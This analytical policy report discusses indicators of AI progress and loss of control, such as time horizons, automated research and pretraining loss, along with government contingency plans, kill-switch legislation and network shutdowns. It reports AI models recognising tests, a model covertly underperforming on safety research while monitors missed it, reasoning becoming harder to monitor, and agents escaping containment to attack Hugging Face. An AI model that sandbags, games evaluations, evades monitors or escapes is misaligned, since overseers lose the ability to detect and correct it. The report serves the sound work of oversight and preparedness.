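Automation of AI research is probably the most valuable indicator. Sarma and colleagues call it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, because AI that improves AI could shorten every other timeline. But an obedient research system and one with hidden goals might produce the same improvements for a long time, so a government that watched only this indicator could learn that AGI was near but not whether the threat was a rival or the AI itself.

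To judge how well developers control their AI agents, a government could track how often the agents act against instructions, how many days pass before the developer notices, and whether the same behavior returns after a fix. It could also watch rival countries for AI laboratories moving under military command, researchers who suddenly stop publishing, or a refusal of inspections that the country used to accept. Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. For example, a country might hide its research because it fears spies, so secrecy alone would be a weak sign of aggression.

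### Can AI complete projects of several weeks?

One trigger Sarma and colleagues suggest is an AI system that can complete multiweek software projects on its own. The closest measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to finish it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

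In November 2026, leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks they could complete was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). If the trend continues, models will be able to complete two-week tasks around March 2027 and four-week tasks around the end of June. AI has not met the trigger by this measure, but a planner whose strategy assumes that AGI is far away should already be preparing to revise that strategy.

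The measurement has large errors. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had very few long tasks at the time, and had often guessed how long people would take to finish them. Its November update added longer ones. METR (2026) found that removing the publicly available tasks cut the same model's estimate by 40 percent. Correcting for errors in the human completion times might reduce the estimates for leading models by about another 30 percent, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

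These corrections would lower the estimates, but forecasters had forecast too little progress. In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. The November figure of a work week, roughly 40 hours, was already at about that 80th percentile with more than a month left in the year.

Success on METR's tasks may not mean that a model can complete a project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that these charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. If the ratio for OpenAI holds, a model with an extrapolated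 horizon of 33 hours could handle the company's actual tasks only up to about an hour long.

METR has found similar gaps, with models doing best where a computer can check the answer. Its *Notes* page reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

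The right measurement depends on what officials want to be warned about. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't, so an agency worried about cyberattacks should take the benchmark results seriously. An agency that wants to know when AI will run a research laboratory should give more weight to how AI performs on messy work inside companies. The trigger would be clearer if it specified the kind of project, the success rate and the amount of human help allowed.

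### Has AI automated half of AI research?

The other suggested trigger is that AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. Whether AI has reached that threshold depends on the measure, as Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on its own progress shows. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI therefore passed 50 percent if an analyst counts the code it wrote, but reached about 12 percent if the analyst counts only changes that needed no human.

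Google DeepMind also found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the laboratory attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said a few weeks later that a major factor in recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

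Both statements may be true. Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind. AI could also have contributed a lot without speeding up progress, if progress would otherwise have slowed because the easy discoveries were gone. An indicator that measures only acceleration would miss that contribution. Still, an analyst should give a report with data more weight than a remark in an interview, and ask the company for newer figures.

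According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

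A speed-up is not the same as a share of research, but a simple model connects them. If AI instantly did a fraction f of the work, and people did the rest at their old pace, then:

Speed of progress = 1 / (1 − f)

If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, so f is 44 percent. The ends of METR's range give 19 and 62 percent, which are on either side of the trigger. The true share could also be higher than the model's estimate, because AI takes time to do its work and a shortage of computing power can slow progress however much of the work AI does.

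The choice of data also affects the estimates. METR's estimate from Anthropic's index of capabilities fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when METR included models from all developers. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### When a company and its reviewer disagree

Anthropic had its own early-warning threshold for automated research, and its outside reviewer, METR, questioned the company's judgment about whether it had been crossed. Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models in August 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's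 safety policy, Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that AI seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

METR's reviewers had seen a private version of the report and much other internal data, so outsiders' lack of information does not fully explain the dispute. Such disputes are likely when a threshold uses a word like "dramatic" or "substantially". A numerical threshold would leave less to argue about, but people could still disagree about the measurement.

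A government could decide in advance who judges whether AI has crossed the threshold and how sure they must be. A 30 percent chance that it has might be enough for officials to hold a meeting, but they would probably want much stronger evidence before shutting down a laboratory.

### The jump in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, an indicator that companies usually keep private. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the results for OpenAI's models since 2022, all tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

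In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation for this, which looks like a strong sign that AI is speeding up its own development. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and, when it fixed the problem, could apply two years of accumulated human research and use a large stock of computing power all at once. The timing fits, because OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together.

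Suppose the jump had an 80 percent chance if AI were accelerating its own development and a 60 percent chance if OpenAI were catching up. An analyst who had put the probability of self-acceleration at 20 percent should then raise it only to 25 percent. The next year of results will be more informative, because a company that is catching up should slow down once it has used its backlog of ideas and spare computing power, while AI that speeds up its own development could keep the loss falling quickly.

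Other measures do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain why two indexes of AI capability stayed on trend while the loss did not. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found acceleration in three of four measures. The fourth gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in recent training.

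A government that tracks only loss can also miss a large improvement in capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results.

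This weakness becomes more serious if companies use the measure to limit themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare their losses and build shared safety standards on them. A company would not pass an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, which would tie the indicator to a clear decision. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responds with Anthropic's own figures and welcomes shared measures, but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could make their models more capable without changing the loss. Pachocki's proposal would therefore need other measurements alongside loss, which it allows for.

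### Saturated tests and private data

AI tests quickly become too easy to serve as indicators. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues included FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in their list of indicators. They described leading models as well below expert level on it and expected it to remain useful much longer than ordinary benchmarks. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of the benchmark's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score had been about 5 percent in July 2025. A warning system therefore needs replacement tests before the old ones become too easy, including some that developers have never seen.

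AI companies often hold the most informative data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful for its conclusions about risk, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This concern is reasonable, but outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points that matter most.

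Public data can also give a false picture of the trend. Mowshowitz points out that, from Anthropic's released models alone, someone could argue that one model was a jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. That argument is much harder to defend once the unreleased models are included. An intelligence agency that relies on public models may therefore be warned months late.

Surveys of a company's employees are a poor substitute for measurements. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and vague questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools, although those tools date from early 2025.

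Sarma and colleagues propose that companies record a standard set of figures, such as how many experiments AI agents run, how often they fail and how much of the code they write. Companies could keep the raw data private for now and share summaries with regulators later. But each company has a reason to wait for the others, because a high figure might attract regulation or reveal its progress to competitors. Voluntary reporting would probably work best if all the leading companies began at the same time.

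### False alarms and triggers without decisions

Even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each month of a serious loss of control, and a monitoring system detects 90 percent of such events but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of ordinary months. Only about 15 percent of its alarms would be real. If an agency watched 20 independent indicators, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm in about 64 percent of ordinary months.

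Officials who receive many false alarms may start to ignore alarms. One remedy is to alert senior officials only when different kinds of evidence agree, such as a test result and an incident report. This reduces false alarms but misses some real events. The rule makes sense for an expensive response, but a single sign may be enough to justify another test.

Many triggers also have no decision attached. Sarma and colleagues want concrete triggers but warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that testers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that indicators are useful mainly for regular assessment and a shared vocabulary.

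Some indicators should trigger a review. Officials can commit to the review in advance but leave its outcome open, because nobody can choose the right response years ahead. The same result could call for different measures depending on what else has happened. Officials could agree, for example, that if models pass a two-week time horizon, a named group will meet within ten days to reconsider every program that assumes AGI is at least a decade away. The group might decide to change nothing, but it would have to explain why.

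### Indicators that the AI itself can distort

Models' ability to recognize tests appears to be a growing problem. METR's *Notes* page describes a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake.

A warning system can become much less informative if models recognize when they are being tested. Suppose an aligned model passes a test 95 percent of the time, and a misaligned model that does not recognize the test passes 30 percent of the time. An analyst who starts with a 33 percent probability of misalignment should lower it to 14 percent after a pass. If the misaligned model recognizes the test and passes 90 percent of the time, the probability should fall only to 32 percent. A pass then provides almost no reassurance, although a failure would still deserve attention.

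Models can also perform below their ability. In OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when researchers presented the work as safety research, compared with about 16 percent on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. It did not say that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, so it is not clear evidence of a hidden plan. But it shows that a low score can reflect unwillingness rather than inability, which matters for any trigger based on measured ability.

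Some developers and governments have hoped to detect such behavior by reading a model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning.

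A government should treat the loss of a monitoring method as an indicator. If inspectors can no longer see how a model reached its answers, a month without warnings is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Independent signs, such as records of computer activity that the model cannot change, then matter more.

### Proposals for a standing early-warning body

Easterly proposes that the US government convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would meet with top intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of Chinese models. The council would consider the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signs and what the government should do if it were true. It would then write a classified assessment of the evidence for and against each scenario and the main gaps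 in knowledge.

The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for what happened next. Easterly argues that the council needs no new agency or law. She compares it with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which competing technology companies already shared threat information with the government. The coordinating office that the Federation of American Scientists suggested could do similar work, but a weekly meeting would be quicker to set up.

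The weekly schedule suits a fast-moving technology. Sarma and colleagues also think that annual assessments would be too slow if AGI arrived in the late 2020s, and they recommend combining many signals, as financial analysts do. But METR needed eleven weeks to assess one company. In most weeks, the council would have to rely on what companies chose to tell it, unless the government had its own inspectors inside them. The companies would also help judge incidents they had caused, so independent scientists should have seats as well.

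The council's central question would bias its members toward alarm. It is a good way to prevent a failure of imagination, but if the members discussed only the most dangerous explanation of OpenAI's falling loss, they might never consider that the company was catching up after two years of delay. They could assign one member to argue for the most ordinary explanation and record how likely each sign would be under both explanations. After a year, the council could compare those records with events and drop the uninformative indicators.

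## Contingency plans and who may act on them

Contingency plans settle in advance who may respond to a warning, and how. A warning is of little use if officials still have to work this out while the danger is growing. The US government had no public plan in June 2026, when it forced a company to withdraw two leading AI models in a single evening under an order it did not publish.

### Why responses should be ready before a crisis

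*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that national security leaders rarely get to choose what they worry about. George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew the United States back in, and Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow before Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but mostly had not planned for the worst forms they might take. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive and think some measures that look infeasible today will seem obvious in hindsight.

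Their examples show that events can overturn a strategy, but not that a ready plan would have led to better decisions, since a president in a hurry can ignore it. The argument for preparing in advance is stronger for practical measures, such as legal powers and backup equipment, which nobody can put in place in a week.

Politics is another reason to prepare. The blogger gabsherm points out in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the chance to pass a law is brief and unpredictable, and that the most influential groups are those that already have a detailed proposal and know the right people. This can also produce bad policy, since a group that has wanted to ban freely downloadable models for years may propose the ban after any accident, even one unrelated to such models. A plan should therefore state when it does not apply.

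AI companies' safety policies do not cover some emergencies. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside computers but cannot improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Other fields have shared rules for emergencies. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators use a standard vocabulary to classify accidents. Without similar rules and terms for AI, a cloud company and a ministry might lose the first day of a crisis to confusion over what "loss of control" means.

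### The parts of a plan

A complete plan has eight parts, and it can fail at any of them.

| Part | What it has to settle | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | What starts the plan | It waits for deaths when the danger is that a system is spreading |
| Diagnosis | Who looks for the cause, and with what access | Investigators cannot see company records |
| Legal authority | Which law permits the action | Legislators wrote the law for a different purpose |
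| Responsible office | Who signs the order | Several agencies each believe they are in charge |
| Action | What officials do, starting with the mildest step | They have no step between a warning and a shutdown |
| Means | The staff, equipment and contacts needed | The company is unable to do what the order says |
| Effects on others | Who loses a service, and what replaces it | A hospital learns about the shutdown when its software stops |
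| Standing down | What ends the emergency | Nobody can say what would be enough |

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would settle several of these. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the events that would allow such an order, including a loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

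The loss-of-control trigger is the more useful of the two, because an AI could spread to thousands of computers before it killed anyone. But it works only if somebody notices the loss of control. OpenAI's models were loose on the internet for four days during the Hugging Face attack, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic found three incidents of its own, dating back as far as April, only when it reviewed old cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Even a homeland security secretary with full legal powers could not have acted in either case until the company knew it had a problem.

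Proposals also disagree about who should be in charge. The bill would give the decision to the Department of Homeland Security. CNAS (2025) recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, lead the government's work on AI risks. It also recommends a working group run jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. The Federation of American Scientists would create a new coordinating office. These arrangements could coexist, but only if a plan specifies which body assesses the danger and which signs the order.

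China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The listing is weaker evidence that they are prepared, because it does not give anyone the means to act. Still, if both countries named an office for AI emergencies, each would know whom to call in the other.

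### A plan for a large cyberattack of unknown origin

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a detailed response plan in place before the crisis. The following outline of such a plan is invented. Its trigger is a cyberattack that disables power or water in at least two American cities, with signs that AI agents are carrying it out.

For the first three days, officials take only steps that make sense whoever is responsible. The secretary of homeland security is in charge. Power and water companies switch to manual control. Cloud companies suspend suspicious accounts and keep copies of their records, rather than disconnecting whole buildings. The State Department tells Beijing that the United States is investigating and asks whether China is seeing the same attack. It does not accuse China or share details of damaged American networks.

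The first phone calls should go to the AI companies, to ask whether the agents are theirs. Asking takes almost no effort, and after the summer of 2026 it is an obvious question. Every leading company would search its records by a deadline, with a legal promise that it would not be punished merely for what it reported honestly and promptly. It could still be liable for any harm its agents did.

Further steps depend on what investigators find.

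| Likely cause | Who takes the lead | What becomes possible | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile state | The National Security Council | Private warnings, sanctions, military options | Sharing technical details with that state |
| Criminals or terrorists | The Justice Department | Arrests and a joint investigation with other countries, including China | Military preparations against states |
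| An AI acting without orders | The Department of Homeland Security | An order to shut the model down, and a worldwide request to remove copies | Public accusations against other states |
| Still unknown after three days | The president | Renewal of the first steps, one week at a time | Nothing |

Officials could ask other countries to look for copies of an escaped AI based only on suspicion, but they would need much better evidence to impose sanctions on China. Two branches of the plan can also be open at the same time, since the causes may overlap.

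A single branch may also need different versions. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, while an outside vendor mistakenly gave Anthropic's models internet access. Somebody could respond to the vendor's mistake by cutting the connection. An unknown flaw is a bigger problem because other attackers can use it, so the plan would also have to include fixing it wherever else the software runs.

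Such a plan helps mostly by saving time. If an attacker doubles the number of computers it controls every six hours, a day spent finding out who may sign an order leaves 16 times as many to clean. The plan would help much less if the attack were over before anyone noticed it, or if investigators never found the cause. If the cause stayed unknown, officials would be renewing manual control of the water supply every week with no test for when to stop, so the outline also needs a rule for ending manual control. For example, a company could return to automatic control after rebuilding its systems from clean copies and running them for ten days without a new intrusion.

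### Shutting down networks and data centers

The most drastic plans are for an AI that nobody can control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prepare an internationally synchronized response to a rogue superintelligence in its early stages. If it were still in one data center, governments would isolate or destroy the building. If it had escaped, they might have to shut down the internet and every computing facility it could have infected, possibly for a long time. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also want emergency "kill switches", stockpiles, citizen defense brigades and ways to govern without computers.

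They call this a second-best strategy and a possible last-ditch one. To work, a shutdown would probably have to come before the system could outthink humanity, when the evidence for acting is likely to be weakest. A president would have to justify cutting off banks and hospitals because of a system that had perhaps done little visible harm and might be very good at persuading people to leave it running.

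In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examined three measures that the United States might take quickly and alone against a rogue AI that had spread around the world, and found none of them reliable.

- Nuclear explosions in space would produce electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. Nobody knows how much equipment would survive, the power grid might not, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for a first strike.
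- The internet has no central switch, because its designers made it redundant. A shutdown would also only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from infected computers, and would have to organize that work without the internet.
- A specialized AI could hunt the rogue one. It might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too.

Vermeer asks whether an electromagnetic pulse would damage the AI more than it damaged people's ability to keep fighting it. The same question applies to the other proposals. Workshop participants in Ottawa feared that extreme countermeasures would cause mass starvation and the loss of knowledge. It would be terrible to inflict that harm and still leave the AI running on shielded or backed-up machines.

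Smaller shutdowns are much more promising. Vermeer left local measures out of the study but suggests that cutting power to a group of data centers would be better than a pulse if officials knew where the AI was. A government can do that on its own territory without asking anyone. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI runs across many computers, so turning off one would not stop it. Companies are instead combining systems that detect suspicious behavior, stop the agents and turn off the resources they use.

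After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." Automation would have helped, since the attack lasted four days without anyone noticing. But OpenAI's new system relies on an AI guard that monitors other models' reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. A false alarm that stops a research agent loses a company an afternoon's work, but one that stops a model running a hospital's schedule could hurt patients. It seems sensible to allow automatic shutdowns for test systems first and to require a human decision for systems that the public depends on.

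A worldwide shutdown would need rivals to cooperate. If copies of an AI were running in ten countries, and each country independently had a 90 percent chance of shutting its copies down in time, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 35 percent. China might also hesitate because it suspected that an American alarm was a trick to stop its data centers, and American officials might suspect the same of a Chinese alarm. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed.

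Talks beforehand could reduce this problem. The two governments could agree on what evidence to show each other, and on shutting down a few data centers at a time so that both could check. Vermeer concludes that coordination before a crisis could create better options than either country would have alone. Some coordination does not require a treaty. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. That would help keep payments moving during an outage, though the board could not order anyone to shut down computers.

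Cass-Beggs and da Mota put one part of this preparation on their "no regrets" list, which is keeping copies of important knowledge, some on paper, in case people lose the internet by accident or have to shut it down. It probably belongs there, because the copies would be useful whether a superintelligence, a war or a solar storm caused the network failure, and their usefulness does not depend on anyone's willingness to give a terrible order.

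### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government's order reached Anthropic on the afternoon of Friday, June 12, 2026, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week but had tightly limited access to Mythos 5 because of fears about its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included Anthropic's own employees who were not US citizens. By late evening, Anthropic had cut off all customers, including Americans, from both models to make sure it complied.

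The government did have a legal tool in the Commerce Department's power to require a license to export certain technologies, and the department applied that requirement to the two models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic says cited "national security authorities."

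Export controls restrict who may have a technology, so they are a poor fit for a model that is unsafe no matter who uses it. An American criminal could misuse such a model as easily as a foreign one. Anthropic thought the U.S. order to suspend access to Fable 5 might stem from a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in the model, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

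The episode's end was as improvised as its beginning. Anthropic restored Fable on July 1. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the license requirement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed a dangerous flaw or officials decided there had never been one.

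A plan might not have changed the decision to act. If the flaw was serious, withdrawing the models within hours was the right response, and few government programs move that fast. But one rehearsal with the company would probably have revealed that it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so a partial ban would become a total one. Officials could then have prepared a milder step, such as blocking only the abilities that worried them, and a test for the models to pass before they returned. Customers could have arranged a substitute.

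Lieu makes much the same complaint, that officials had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world." Lieu's bill would provide intermediate steps, but it might not have covered the June case. There had been no public report of deaths, large damage or a loss of control, only concern about what the models could do. To cover such a case, Congress would need to add a trigger for a serious flaw that testers find before anybody exploits it. That trigger would be much easier to misuse, because officials would be acting on a prediction.

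### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Union, in contrast, had powers made for the purpose but responded slowly. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission gained these powers only weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

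By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The investigations may not progress far, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

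An investigation can reasonably take months once the hacking is over, but the same powers would have been little help while the agents were active. Keeping a model off the European market does not stop its developer from testing a copy in California, and a fine comes long after the damage. A European plan for the next incident would need a faster way to intervene, such as a duty officer who can reach each company's security team at night, and an agreement with Washington about who may order a test to stop. The Commission could also settle the argument about research before another case depends on it.

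### Old plans, secret plans and emergency powers

Plans for AI will age quickly. A plan that relies on a company shutting down its own servers becomes useless once anyone can download an equally capable model. Mengesha warns that even the indicators behind a plan decay into occasional check-ins if nobody pays to maintain them. Planners can limit the damage by separating what changes slowly, such as who may sign an order, from the technical instructions, which may need revision every few months. Phone numbers also go out of date, and an agency could check them twice a year by calling all of them on a Sunday night.

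It is harder to decide how secret the plans should be. Attackers would want to read a government's plans, and an AI with access to its network might read them too. But if only a few officials have seen a plan, they may not notice that it depends on a company that can't carry it out. Mengesha's proposed register offers a compromise. Companies, cloud providers and agencies would file what they would do in given scenarios, at what threshold and with what resources. The scenarios could be public, while only the organizations involved would see the responses and check them for gaps. Some participants might have to post a bond, which they would lose if their threshold was reached and they failed to act.

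The most serious objection is that a government could abuse these powers. An official who can switch off an AI model can punish a company that has criticized the president, or shut down a chatbot before an election. People who sincerely believe in the emergency may also press for shortcuts, like the players in Two Moonshots who wanted an aggressive response to China. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the homeland security secretary to consult two other officials, but all three serve the same president.

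Short time limits would be a better check. An order could lapse after seven days unless a judge with security clearance renewed it, and the government could be required to publish its reasons within a month, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A judge might lift an order that was needed, because the technical evidence is difficult and the company would have better experts. That risk is smaller if the government can return with new evidence the next day. With a seven-day limit, the June order would have needed two renewals before the models were available again, and each time officials would have had to explain what was still wrong with them.
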